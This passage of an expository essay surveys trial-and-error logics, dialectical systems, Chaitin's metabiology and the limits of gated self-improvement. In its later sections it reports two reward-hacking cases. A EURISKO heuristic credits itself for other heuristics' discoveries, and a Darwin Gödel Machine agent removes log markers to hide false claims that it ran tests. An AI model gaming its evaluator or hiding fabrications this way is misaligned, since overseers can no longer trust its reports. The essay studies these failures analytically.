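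The same method can complete PA. The reasoner goes through all the sentences of arithmetic in a fixed order and accepts each one unless it contradicts PA together with the sentences already accepted. No program can carry out that test in general, so the reasoner guesses that each sentence passes. If a contradiction turns up, it corrects the guess and redoes its guesses from the next sentence on. Every sentence eventually gets a final verdict. The result is consistent and complete, because a sentence A fails the test only if PA and the accepted sentences before it prove ¬A. The first incompleteness theorem does not rule this out, since no program can list the sentences that are finally accepted.

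However, the result cannot be the set of all true arithmetical sentences. Arithmetic can describe what a program does, so every set computable in the limit is definable by an arithmetical formula. By Tarski's theorem, no such formula defines the set of true arithmetical sentences. Any complete and consistent theory that a program reaches in this way therefore contains a false sentence.

### Experimental logics

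Robert Jeroslow (1975), in *Experimental Logics and Δ⁰₂-Theories*, used this idea to model theories that change over time. (Δ⁰₂ is logicians' name for the sets that are computable in the limit.) An *experimental logic* is a relation H(t, φ), which a program can check, meaning that the reasoner accepts the sentence φ at time t. The reasoner may change its axioms or its rules of inference between one time and the next, as long as it does so mechanically. Jeroslow's version also records the reasoner's justification for φ. Petr Hájek (1977), in *Experimental Logics and Π⁰₃ Theories*, left the justification out and defined three notions:

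- φ is *recurring* if the reasoner accepts it at infinitely many times.
- φ is *stable* if the reasoner accepts it at all but finitely many times.
- The logic is *convergent* if every recurring sentence is stable.

Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, illustrate how a sentence can recur without being stable. Suppose a reasoner conjectures that no such pair lies above 100, and so accepts "there are only finitely many twin primes". Each time it finds a pair above its bound, it drops that sentence for one step, then raises the bound and accepts the sentence again. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many twin primes. If there are, the reasoner will accept and drop this false sentence infinitely often; if not, it will eventually stop dropping it.

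The theorems of a convergent experimental logic are the sentences that it eventually accepts for good. The sets of theorems that such logics can have are exactly the sets computable in the limit. Without convergence, the stable sentences can form any set definable as "there is an x such that, for every y, a certain check succeeds". The recurring sentences can form any set definable as "for every x there is a y such that a certain check succeeds".

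Jeroslow also proved an incompleteness theorem for these logics. If a convergent experimental logic is consistent, and its theorems include those of PA and are closed under ordinary logical reasoning, then some true sentence of Turing's form, "every number has property P" for a property that a program can check, is not one of its theorems. The following proof, which simplifies Godziszewski's, assumes that every true sentence of this form is a theorem and derives a contradiction.

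1. The logic then also accepts every true sentence of the form "for some n, every number m passes a check that depends on n". If such a sentence is true, it is true for a particular n. For that n it is a true sentence of Turing's form, which the logic accepts, and the sentence about some n follows.
2. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D that PA proves equivalent to "D is not recurring", or "there is a time after which the logic never accepts D". This has the form in step 1.
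3. If D is not recurring, D is true, so by step 1 the logic accepts it for good. D is then recurring after all.
4. D is therefore recurring, and by convergence it is stable. "There is a time after which the logic always accepts D" is true and has the form in step 1, so the logic accepts it too.
5. That sentence implies that D is recurring, which is equivalent to ¬D. The logic accepts both D and ¬D, so it is inconsistent.

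A convergent logic can still be complete, as the completion of PA was. But if a complete logic misses a true sentence of Turing's form, it must accept that sentence's negation, which is the false claim that some number fails a check that every number in fact passes. The falsehood that Tarski's theorem guarantees can thus be of the simplest kind, like ¬Con(PA).

Godziszewski sharpens the theorem by considering only the sentences of Turing's form that PA neither proves nor refutes. All of them are true, since PA refutes every false one. Adding them to PA therefore gives the same theory as adding all true sentences of Turing's form, and this theory is not computable in the limit. Assuming that the human mind is a computing device, he concludes that the undecidable sentences of arithmetic are not learnable, and that this explains why people find them hard.

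The proof does not fully support the conclusion. A program can learn in the limit which sentences of Turing's form PA leaves open. It first assumes that a sentence is open, then changes its answer if it finds a proof or a refutation. But it cannot learn the set of everything that follows from PA and these sentences. The twin prime example shows why. If "no twin primes lie above n" is true for some n, it implies that there are finitely many twin primes, but a reasoner trying one n after another may never settle. The theorem does not imply that any individual undecidable sentence is unlearnable.

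### A logic that proves its own consistency

The second incompleteness theorem is easier to get around, at least in theory. An example adapted from Feferman's 1960 work uses a fixed list of PA's axioms. At time t, the reasoner takes the first t axioms and checks whether any number up to t codes a proof of a contradiction from them. If so, it drops axioms from the end of the list until no such proof remains. It then accepts every sentence that can be proved from the remaining axioms by a proof whose code number is at most t.

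PA proves that this reasoner never accepts 0 = 1, because it removes enough axioms to block any proof of 0 = 1 it could otherwise have used. If PA is consistent, the reasoner never shortens the list, so the logic is convergent and its theorems are exactly those of PA. One of these theorems is "0 = 1 is not recurring", which states the logic's own consistency.

The second incompleteness theorem does not apply to "recurring" because, like Rosser's predicate, "recurring" is not a standard provability predicate. It satisfies the first two derivability conditions, so by Löb's argument it must violate the third. For some sentences A, PA does not prove that if A is recurring, then "A is recurring" is also recurring.

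The reasoner has learned that it would drop axioms if it found a contradiction, but it has not learned that it will never have to drop any of PA's axioms, because that claim is equivalent to Con(PA).

Philosophers are interested in experimental logics because of a dispute over mechanism, the view that the human mind works like a machine. Some opponents of mechanism argue that people can know they are consistent, whereas by Gödel's theorem a machine cannot. In *Experimental Logics, Mechanism and Knowable Consistency* (2012), Martin Kaså discusses Allen Hazen's suggestion about what Jeroslow's logics contribute to this dispute, and doubts that they show how a reasoner could know its own consistency. He returned to the question in his thesis, *Truth and Proof in the Long Run* (2017), which examines what it means for something to be provable "in the long run". The example above supports his doubts,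 because a reasoner that knows it will always repair itself may still not know which of its present beliefs will survive the repairs.

### Magari's dialectical systems

An experimental logic can change its axioms by any mechanical rule. In the 1970s, Roberto Magari proposed a particular rule in his *dialectical systems*, which try to accept the statements a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on from a fixed list, in that order. At each stage, a separate program derives more consequences from the statements the system currently accepts.

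Andrews and San Mauro describe these systems and their variants using a string of places, one for each statement that the system has considered so far. Each place contains a statement or the mark ∗, which shows that the system has rejected the statement proposed for it. Four operations change the string:

- *Expansion* adds the next statement on the list at the end.
- *Contraction* cuts the string back to an earlier point.
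- *Excision* replaces the last statement in the string with ∗.
- *Replacement* puts a different statement in place of the last one.

At each stage, Magari's original systems check whether they have derived a contradiction from their current string of statements. If not, they extend the string. If so, they cut it back to the shortest initial part that gives the contradiction, then remove the last statement of that part without replacing it.

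Suppose that a₀ and a₁ contradict each other and that the system discovers this at stage 3. The run begins like this:

| Stage | String | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty | add a₀ |
| 1 | a₀ | add a₁ |
| 2 | a₀, a₁ | add a₂ |
| 3 | a₀, a₁, a₂ | contradiction: cut back to a₀, a₁ and excise a₁ |
| 4 | a₀, ∗ | add a₂ |
| 5 | a₀, ∗, a₂ | add a₃ |

The system drops a₂ at stage 4, although a₂ had nothing to do with the contradiction, and restores it one stage later. It keeps a₀ and rejects a₁ only because a₀ comes first in the list. If a₁ had come first, the system would have kept a₁ and rejected a₀, regardless of which is true. The list order determines which axioms the system gives up, as the entrenchment ordering does in AGM.

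A rejected statement can also return. If the system rejects a₁ and later finds that a₀ is contradictory by itself, it cuts the string back to a single ∗ and proposes a₁ again at the next stage. The first n places can undergo at most 2ⁿ − 1 excisions, assuming that the system finds no contradiction when it accepts nothing from the list. This limit follows from treating the places as digits of a binary number, with 1 for a place that holds its statement or is still waiting for it, and 0 for a place marked ∗. Each excision lowers the number. For example, the first two places start at 11, and the longest possible sequence of excisions takes them through 10, 01 and 00.

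The *limiting belief set* consists of the statements the system eventually accepts and never drops again. Every place in one of Magari's systems eventually settles, but the system can't determine when. Andrews and San Mauro write that "no finite stage can ever certify consistency", because this would mean verifying that a certain search never ends.

### A false axiom that survives

Andrews and San Mauro also let a system treat some statements as given, and use them in derivations without ever considering whether to drop them. An agent could treat PA's axioms this way and use a list that starts with

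- a₀ = ¬Con(PA)
- a₁ = Con(PA).

The agent accepts a₀ and then a₁, soon finds that they contradict each other, and drops a₁. Only a contradiction between a₀ and PA could then make it drop a₀, and there is none if PA is consistent, because PA + ¬Con(PA) is then consistent too. The agent therefore permanently accepts that PA is inconsistent, while still using PA in every derivation. If the two sentences had come in the opposite order, it would have kept Con(PA) permanently, assuming that PA is sound.

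The false axiom ¬Con(PA) also prevents the agent from ever permanently accepting some other sentences, such as the consistency of set theory, because PA proves that if set theory is consistent, so is PA. The agent gains little from the axiom, since Godziszewski proves that every theorem of PA + ¬Con(PA) that has Turing's form is already a theorem of PA.

Further searching would never correct the mistake. An agent that took an axiom's survival through a million stages as evidence that it is true would be as confident in ¬Con(PA) as an agent with the other list would be in Con(PA).

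A list that contains only sentences of Turing's form gives a much better result. If PA remains the given theory and is sound, it eventually refutes every false sentence on the list. The reasoner may temporarily drop a true sentence because it conflicts with a false one ahead of it, but restores it after PA refutes the false one. The limiting belief set consists of exactly the true sentences on the list, including Con(PA). This is compatible with Jeroslow's theorem because the list omits sentences of other forms, including many that follow from the ones on it.

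An agent can reach every true sentence of Turing's form by trial and error, but only if it leaves other sentences off its list of candidate axioms. If it lists every sentence of arithmetic, in any order that a program can produce, it reaches a complete theory, and by Jeroslow's theorem that theory is wrong about some sentence of Turing's form. Listing Con(PA) first makes the theory right about Con(PA), but it is still wrong about some other sentence of that form.

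### Replacing a statement instead of dropping it

Magari's rule is severe because it discards nearly right statements along with hopeless ones. Mathematicians often repair a flawed claim instead. For example, the number 2 refutes "all prime numbers are odd", and the natural response is to replace it with "all prime numbers greater than 2 are odd".

Later versions of the systems allow such repairs. They have a function r that gives a replacement r(a) for every statement a, and repeatedly applying r never leads back to a statement already tried. *p-dialectical systems* find only counterexamples, and replace a statement each time they find one. *q-dialectical systems* treat counterexamples the same way, but they can also find contradictions, and they remove a statement when they do. The derivation program determines whether the system has found a contradiction or a counterexample, and the theory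 puts no further conditions on what counts as a counterexample.

Replacement creates a new risk, which is that the replacements may never end. Suppose the first statement is "no prime is greater than 10", and each replacement multiplies the bound by 10. There are infinitely many primes, so every version has a counterexample. Each time the system finds one, it also discards everything after the first place, so no later belief ever becomes permanent. Such a system has a *loop*, and a system in which every place eventually settles is *loopless*. No program can decide for every system whether it is loopless.

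When a q-system has a loop, trial and error loses its advantage over ordinary proof. The original definition counts as final everything that follows from the settled beliefs before the loop. There are finitely many such beliefs, so a program can list their consequences. *Trial and Error Mathematics I* (2016) shows that q-systems with loops reach exactly the sets that a program can list and that leave out an infinite collection of statements a program can also list. The failed replacements in the loop form one such collection.

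The final beliefs of a q-system, which combines excision and replacement, can depend on how quickly it derives each consequence. Amidei, Andrews and colleagues (2018) prove in *Trial and Error Mathematics* that this cannot happen in a p-system. If a statement leads to both a contradiction and a counterexample, a q-system that finds the contradiction first excises the statement. If it finds the counterexample first, it replaces the statement, and the replacement may be permanent. Two agents with the same list, logic and replacements could therefore settle on different beliefs because they searched for proofs in a different order.

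### What the permanent beliefs have in common

The limiting belief set of a loopless system contains all its consequences, at least among the statements on the list. Suppose a statement b on the list follows from the permanent beliefs, but the system rejects b for good because of a contradiction. Then b contradicts the permanent beliefs ahead of it. Since b also follows from permanent beliefs, some finite set of permanent beliefs is contradictory. The system would eventually find that contradiction and drop one of those beliefs, so they could not all be permanent. The same argument applies if the system rejects b because of a counterexample.

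The agent's beliefs are guaranteed to be consistent and to contain all their logical consequences only in the limit, not at any given stage.

The *Turing degrees* of limiting belief sets are also restricted. Two sets have the same Turing degree if they are equally hard to decide, meaning that a program with access to the membership answers for either one could decide the other. For every loopless system of any of the three kinds, the limiting belief set has the same degree as some set that a program can list, even though a program may not be able to list the belief set itself. Conversely, every set that a program can list has the same degree as the limiting belief set of some dialectical system and of some p-dialectical system.

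The three kinds of system differ more in how often they may have to revise what they accept. For Magari's systems, a program can use the bound of 2ⁿ − 1 excisions to calculate in advance how many changes each statement could undergo. With replacement, a place may go through any finite number of statements before it settles, and there may be no way to calculate a bound. The Ershov hierarchy classifies sets that are computable in the limit by the number of changes they require. San Mauro reports in *Trial and error mathematics* that the dialectical sets all lie within one low level of this hierarchy, whereas p- and q-dialectical sets appear at every level.

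This difference also affects which completions of PA a system can reach. Amidei and colleagues consider systems that derive sentences using classical logic. If such a system is loopless and its list contains every sentence, its permanent beliefs are complete, for much the same reason as in the first example of completing PA. With this restriction, dialectical and q-dialectical systems reach the same completions, all of which have a computable bound on the number of changes. The p-dialectical systems reach others. For any family of sets computable in the limit, if a program can list procedures for computing them, Amidei and colleagues construct a p-dialectical system whose permanent beliefs form a completion of PA outside the family.

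They say that they care more about what these systems can compute than about how well the systems describe mathematical practice. For example, every completion contains false sentences, and the constructions are designed to make the completions complicated rather than accurate.

### Using both contradictions and counterexamples

The 2018 paper left open whether a q-dialectical system could reach a limiting belief set that no p-dialectical system reaches. Andrews and San Mauro proved in 2025 that one can, using general derivation programs that need not follow classical logic. Under their definitions, every p-system is also a q-system that never finds a contradiction. Together with their theorem, this means that q-systems are strictly more powerful.

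This is consistent with the result about completions, in which p-systems do better, because the derivations there have to follow classical logic. A q-system then has to remove a statement that contradicts earlier ones, while a p-system replaces it. Without that requirement, a q-system can treat the same conflict as a counterexample and do whatever the p-system does.

The proof constructs a q-system whose final beliefs differ from those of every p-system. For each p-system, the proof uses three statements, a₀, a₁ and a₂, where a₂ is the replacement for a₀.

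1. Wait until the opponent has accepted all three statements and its own replacement for a₀ is known. If it never accepts them all, the two systems already differ. If it has them in a different order from the q-system, go to step 3.
2. Make the q-system drop a₀ in whichever way the opponent can't imitate. If the opponent would replace a₀ with a₂, let the q-system find a contradiction. It excises a₀, which leaves a₁ ahead of a₂, but the opponent can drop a₀ only by putting a₂ in its place, ahead of a₁. If the opponent has any other replacement, let the q-system find a counterexample. Now the q-system has a₂ ahead of a₁, and the opponent has a₁ ahead of a₂.
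3. Two of the statements are now in opposite orders in the two systems. Call them u and v, with v first in the q-system and u first in the opponent. Let u and v contradict each other, so that the q-system excises u. To match it, the opponent has to find a counterexample to u.
4. Let v lead to a contradiction by itself. The q-system excises v, and u comes back, because its only conflict was with v. The opponent's counterexample to u did not depend on v, which came later in its string. It can take u back only by dropping some other belief that the q-system keeps.

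Andrews and San Mauro have to make the q-system defeat infinitely many opponents. They can't wait for one to respond before starting on the next, since some never respond, so they rank the opponents. When the strategy against one opponent acts, the strategies against all lower-ranked opponents start again with new statements. Each strategy acts only finitely often, so each one eventually runs without interruption. This technique, the *finite-injury priority method*, goes back to work by Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik in the 1950s.

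Andrews and San Mauro conclude that an adaptive agent needs both kinds of revision, because one that relies on counterexamples alone may miss inconsistencies in its beliefs. The theorem shows only that the two operations together can produce a set of beliefs that replacement alone cannot. It gives no reason to expect those beliefs to be truer, because its statements have no content beyond the conflicts that the proof assigns to them. If a q-system used the ordinary rules of logic, with PA as its given theory and ¬Con(PA) first on its list, it would still keep ¬Con(PA) forever, since it would find neither a contradiction nor a number that refutes it.

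## Can a reasoner improve its axioms by variation and selection?

Magari's dialectical systems take their candidate axioms from a fixed list. A reasoner could instead make new candidates by randomly altering the statements it already accepts and discarding the ones that turn out badly, much as mutation and natural selection do with genes. How much its axioms improve depends mostly on the test it uses to select them.

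### One fixed rule, changing statements

An unsigned blog post, *Computationally Universal Inference Systems as a Model for General Intelligence* (2021), describes a mind that works this way. Ella Hoeppner probably wrote it, since her *Inference and Universality* sets out a nearly identical framework. Dennis Hackethal's *15 theories of agi* introduces her as a software engineer and independent researcher on artificial general intelligence (AGI).

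The proposal starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism. It gives a mind five parts:

- a universe U of possible statements
- the set S of statements that the mind currently holds
- a fixed rule of inference, which takes a finite sequence of statements and returns a set of statements
- a conjecture function, which assigns a probability to each possible new statement, given S
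- an opposition function, which pairs each statement with its opposite.

A fixed rule seems to clash with Popper's outlook, since a mind's ways of drawing conclusions may be wrong too. The post addresses this with a rule that treats some statements as programs. If the first statement in a sequence is a program and the rest are ordinary statements, the rule runs the program on the rest and returns its output. Otherwise, it returns nothing.

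Hoeppner illustrates the idea with a much smaller rule that acts on whole numbers and two symbols, A and M. The rule takes a symbol and two numbers, and returns the numbers' sum if the symbol is A or their product if it is M. Suppose a mind holds A and 2. When the rule is applied to every available sequence, the mind gains 4, and when it is applied again, the mind gains 6 and 8. A mind that holds M and 2 also gains 4 first, but then gains 8 and 16. Exchanging one statement for another therefore changes the mind from adding to multiplying, even though the rule stays the same.

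A *computationally universal* rule accepts any program in the place where this one accepts only A or M, so it can imitate every computable rule of inference. Searching for better rules then becomes a search for better sets of statements. In the versions the post defines, however, a program's output never counts as a program, so the mind can't get new rules by reasoning alone and has to conjecture all of them.

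The mind repeats a cycle:

1. It draws a new statement at random from the conjecture function and adds it to S.
2. It derives everything that follows from the enlarged set.
3. If the consequences include no statement together with its opposite, it keeps the enlarged set.
4. If they do, it drops statements until what remains has no contradictory consequences.

The post borrows its way of generating conjectures from genetic algorithms, which evolve a population of candidate solutions to a problem. If the statements are strings of 0s and 1s, the mind can make a new one by flipping a random bit of an old one, or by joining the beginning of one to the end of another.

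### A contradiction test that may never finish

No program can carry out this cycle in general. One obstacle is that the universal rule may run a program that never stops. Hoeppner removes this obstacle with a rule that runs one step of a program per application and stores the intermediate state as another statement. Every application then finishes, and if the program stops, a later application extracts its result.

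The other obstacle is that step 2 requires all the consequences, and there may be infinitely many. For any program M, we can give the mind a statement s and a program that simulates M and outputs the negation of s if M stops. The consequences are contradictory exactly when M stops, so a procedure that could always complete the test would solve the halting problem.

A practical version would keep the conjecture provisionally and drop something if it later found a contradiction. This version is a dialectical system with a random list, so it too could keep ¬Con(PA) forever.

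The choice of opposition function matters a good deal, although the post suggests that any function will work because the mind will evolve towards consistency with whichever one it has. In the post's bit-string version, programs start with 1 and derived statements start with 0, and one example function makes two strings opposites if they differ only in the first bit. Under that function, two derived statements can never contradict each other, and the only contradictions are between a program and an ordinary statement with the same remaining bits. Consistency under an arbitrary pairing of strings also has no obvious connection with truth.

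The author concedes a gap in step 4. Dropping every statement would remove any contradiction, but it would throw away everything the mind had learned. The author wants a way to choose what to drop while preserving valuable explanations, but has not found one, and calls this the most important unsolved problem in AGI.

An earlier post on the same blog, *The Current State of CTP Theory* (2020), had developed part of this idea. Its example is a mind that believes that a certain cat is calico, that all calico cats are female and that the cat is male. The mind derives both that the cat is female and that it is not. Deleting "the cat is female" doesn't help, because the mind will derive it again from its other beliefs. The mind therefore records the premises of each derived statement, as in Pantelis's method, and traces the contradiction back to the conjectures that produced it, which are the statements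 it can usefully drop.

This narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. Removing a statement never creates a contradiction, so a mind that cares only about avoiding contradictions has no reason to keep any statement. The 2020 post therefore adds *requirements*, which specify kinds of statement the mind wants to have. Its example is the planet Mercury, whose observed motion contradicted Newton's theory of gravity. Astronomers could have escaped the contradiction by giving up Newton's theory, but if they also required a theory that predicts the planets' positions, they would still have had a problem until Einstein supplied one. Requirements serve the same purpose as AGM's entrenchment ordering, and they raise the same question of where the mind gets them.

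### Chaitin's mutating programs

The 2021 proposal does not indicate how long a mind would wait for a useful conjecture. Gregory Chaitin proved a theorem about waiting times in a simpler model. Chaitin is a founder of algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. In this model, part of what he calls *metabiology*, a single program mutates at random, and a mutation is kept only if it makes the program fitter.

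In the basic model, a program's fitness is the size of the number it outputs. Let BB(N), the *busy beaver* function, be the largest number that any program of at most N bits can output before stopping. BB grows faster than every computable function, so any fixed method of naming large numbers eventually falls short of it, and a program with a better method always exists.

Chaitin's proof uses another quantity, Ω, which is the sum of 2^−|p| over all programs p that stop, where |p| is the length of p in bits. (In the programming language used, no program can be the beginning of another, which keeps the sum below 1.) The first N bits of Ω are enough to solve the halting problem for every program of up to N bits. We run all programs in parallel and add 2^−|p| to a running total whenever a program p stops. Once the total reaches the number formed by the first N bits of Ω, any program of up to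 N bits that is still running will never stop, because if it did, the total would exceed Ω.

Metabiology bears on axioms because a better estimate of Ω gives an agent a better axiom. An agent that adopted the first N bits of Ω as an axiom could settle every sentence of Turing's form for which a program of at most N bits searches for counterexamples.

In a simplified version of the model, the mutating program stores a lower bound for Ω, starting at 0. Mutation k adds 2^−k to the bound and survives if the new bound is still below Ω.

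1. At the start, the gap between the bound and Ω is less than 1.
2. When mutation 1 comes up, it survives if the gap is more than 1/2, and then it shrinks the gap by 1/2. If it fails, the gap was already smaller than 1/2. Either way the gap is now less than 1/2.
3. The next time mutation 2 comes up, the gap falls below 1/4 for the same reason, and so on.
4. Once mutations 1 to N have come up in that order, with any others in between, the gap is less than 2^−N.

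Mutations with short descriptions are more probable. Describing the number k takes a little more than log₂ k bits, so mutation k has a probability somewhat below 1/k and an expected wait somewhat above k. Adding the waits for k = 1 to N gives about N², apart from logarithmic factors. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2017) reports Chaitin's result in this form and contrasts it with the exponential time that uniformly random mutations would need. The process is faster because it keeps partial successes, whereas guessing all N bits at once would take about 2^N attempts.

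The difficulty is the survival test. If the new bound is below Ω, running enough programs will confirm it, because the running total will eventually pass the bound. If the bound is too high, the run never ends, and the agent can never conclude that the mutation failed. The provability predicate has the same asymmetry. *On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution* (2011) points out that the model needs an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can decide. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) notes that the rule of evolution is uncomputable. Chaitin knew this, and his *Life as Evolving Software* has a section called "Hidden use of oracles".

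The oracle weakens the analogy with evolution considerably. The figure of about N² counts mutations and assumes that each one is checked instantly and without error. Without the oracle, an agent could raise its lower bound on Ω only when the running total confirmed the increase. The lower bound would still approach Ω, but the wait for its first N bits to become correct grows roughly as fast as the busy beaver function. *On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution* uses this waiting time to define a variant of that function. Chaitin offered his theorem as evidence that Darwinian evolution is adequate to produce what biologists observe. The theorem shows that cumulative selection needs far fewer trials than blind guessing when an oracle scores each trial perfectly, but no such oracle is available for organisms or axioms.

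*Emergence and Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Systems and Observers* (Abrahão and Zenil, 2021) discusses a version with limits on running time, which needs at most on the order of n²(log n)² mutations. A time limit makes the test computable, but it also changes the target, because only what a program does within the limit can count toward its success.

### Programs that rewrote their own methods

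Douglas Lenat tried variation and selection on real programs long before metabiology. His program AM, finished in 1976, explored elementary mathematics by altering short programs that defined concepts, and it arrived at the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture. AM chose which concepts to try and which to pursue using a couple of hundred rules of thumb, called *heuristics*, that it could not change. Its successor, EURISKO, altered and evaluated heuristics as well.

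Lenat and John Seely Brown explained in 1984 why varying heuristics was harder than varying AM's concepts. The concepts were short programs in the language Lisp, which is close enough to elementary mathematics that a small random change often produced another meaningful concept. A random change to a heuristic usually produced nonsense. EURISKO therefore stored each heuristic as a structure with many labelled parts, chosen so that small changes would tend to make sense. The same concern applies to the 2021 proposal, because flipping a random bit in a program will nearly always break it.

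EURISKO's best-known success was in a science-fiction war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. Lenat entered EURISKO's fleets in the American championship in 1981 and 1982 and won both times. He had filtered the program's ideas as it ran, and he gave himself about 60 percent of the credit.

Each heuristic in EURISKO had a numerical worth, which rose when the heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery. One newly created heuristic soon had almost the highest worth possible, and at first Lenat could not see why. He found that whenever another heuristic produced a highly rated conjecture, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. This kind of trick was hard to prevent because the heuristics could modify any safeguard he wrote into the program. He eventually made a small part of the code impossible for them to modify. Most of the evidence about EURISKO comes from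 Lenat's own papers, but he had no motive to invent this failure.

Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced a similar system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in 2025. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Zhang and her colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, each consisting of a fixed language model and a program that governs how the model uses tools and edits files. At each step it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with good scores and few descendants. That agent examines a record of its failures, proposes a change and edits its own program. The system then tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

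After 80 such steps, the best agent solved 50 percent of a set of problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, up from 20 percent for the original agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Zhang and her colleagues ran two controls. In one, the original agent wrote all the modifications, so improvements in coding could not feed back into the search. In the other, the system had no archive and always modified the latest version. Both improved less than the full system, which suggests that self-modification and the archive each contributed.

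In a separate experiment, Zhang and her colleagues asked the system to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have run tests. The scoring program detected such claims by looking for certain markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which left the fabrication undetected. EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic had exploited the same weakness some forty years earlier.

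In the terms of the little theory of even numbers, the Darwin Gödel Machine changes the program but not the axioms or rules of inference. A benchmark score is the only evidence that a change was good, and that evidence is now weaker. The problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people had screened for fairness. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark as flawed (*SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). The rise from 20 to 50 percent is still some evidence of improvement, because the first and last agents used the same language model, but neither figure reliably measures how well the agent writes software.

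### A candidate that is good only if rejected

Some difficulties of this kind would remain even with a better benchmark. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study a *gate*, a program that always halts and accepts or rejects a proposed change to an agent. They ask whether a gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else.

Agents are programs, and in the simplest case an agent's true score is 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0. If it outputs anything else or runs forever, its true score is 0. Let p be the current agent, which outputs 0 and so scores 0. Consider a candidate q that does the following when given the input 0:

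- It runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
- If the gate accepts, q outputs 0.
- If the gate rejects, q outputs 1.

Kleene's recursion theorem, the diagonal lemma's counterpart for programs, lets a program refer to its own code in this way. If the gate accepts q, it has accepted a candidate no better than p, and if it rejects q, it has rejected an improvement, so every gate makes at least one mistake. The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as programs can reach two values, one higher than the other.

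The same construction applies to axioms. Suppose a gate decides which sentences to add to PA. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D that PA proves equivalent to "the gate rejects D", so D is false if the gate accepts it and true if the gate rejects it. Either mistake does little harm, because the gate always halts and PA can therefore prove what it does with D. If the gate accepts D, PA refutes D, and the agent can find the contradiction by running the gate once. If the gate rejects D, PA already proves D, so the agent doesn't need it as an axiom. A false axiom like ¬Con(PA) is more dangerous, because no finite check exposes it.

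Moser and colleagues then make the task easier. A *searcher* receives the code of a program that generates proposals and, instead of judging them all, only has to return one improvement if there is one. Every searcher still fails on some generator. The proof uses a generator whose first proposal runs the searcher on that same generator. If the searcher returns this proposal, the proposal outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If the searcher returns anything else, or nothing, the proposal outputs 1 and the searcher has missed the only improvement, because all the other proposals are copies of the current agent.

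Randomness does not help. Suppose a gate tosses coins, halts however they fall, and errs on any given candidate with probability at most 1/3. It then has only finitely many possible runs on each candidate, so a deterministic program could work through them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept the candidate when that probability is at least 1/2. That program would be a gate that never errs, which the first theorem rules out.

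Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to construct a candidate on which the gate fails, but such a candidate still exists, and the gate's past decisions may reveal enough to imitate it. Giving the gate a memory does not help, since for each state of its memory there is some candidate on which it fails. Moser and colleagues exempt gates that consult a human, on the grounds that a human is not a program that always halts. But if the reviewer always reaches a verdict and a program could simulate the reviewer, the theorem covers that gate as well.

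Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the ingredients of these proofs are classical and that the theorem about gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no program can decide any nontrivial property of what other programs compute. The new contributions they claim are the formal model of gated self-improvement, the explicit construction of the candidate, the extension to searchers, and the results about bounded tests and repeated updates. They checked the two impossibility theorems and the main result on bounded tests in Lean.

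The theorems concern guarantees that hold for every possible candidate. They don't indicate how often a gate would err in practice, and they allow a gate that makes only one kind of mistake. For example, a gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad change. A more useful gate accepts a change only if it comes with a proof, in some fixed sound theory, that the change raises the true score. Such a gate must miss infinitely many improvements. No program can list all the improvements, because it would have to recognize current agents that score 0 by running forever. But a program can list all the changes that have such proofs, so if the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to that list would produce the complete list that no program can generate.

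### A rising score and a falling one

The guarantees hold again if the gate evaluates only bounded behaviour. Moser and colleagues set fixed limits on the number of steps a candidate may run, the number of candidates, and the time for generating each one. An agent's measured score is now 1 if it outputs 1 within the step limit, and 0 otherwise. A searcher can simulate every candidate up to the limit and return the first one whose measured score is higher. The self-referring candidate no longer works. The searcher would have to simulate it for the full number of steps, so a candidate that ran the searcher inside itself would run out of time.

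What the searcher guarantees is an improvement in the measured score, and repeated improvements in that score can make the agent worse. To show this, Moser and colleagues count the tasks an agent solves and construct a series of agents, each of which solves one more task quickly than the last but fails on one more task altogether. With six tasks, the series looks like this:

| Agent | Solved within the limit | Solved after the limit | Never solved | Measured score | True score |
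|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts every update because the measured score rises at each step. After three decisions that are correct by the gate's own standard, the agent solves half as many tasks as it did at the start. This happens because the gate can't distinguish slow successes from failures without waiting longer. The loss doesn't depend on self-reference or on anyone trying to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger limit, which would reveal the loss in this example. They leave open how quickly the scores can diverge if the program proposing the changes adapts to the re-evaluation schedule.

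An agent that tests axioms by searching for contradictions up to some proof length is in the same position. Suppose an axiom settles several open questions but leads to a contradiction only through proofs longer than that limit. A score that counts settled questions and subtracts the contradictions found so far would be higher for that axiom than for a true one that settles fewer questions.

### Changes that destroy the ability to learn

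A change can also improve an agent's true performance now but make it less able to learn later. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (2025) analyses this using statistical learning theory, the study of when a rule that fits past examples will also fit new ones.

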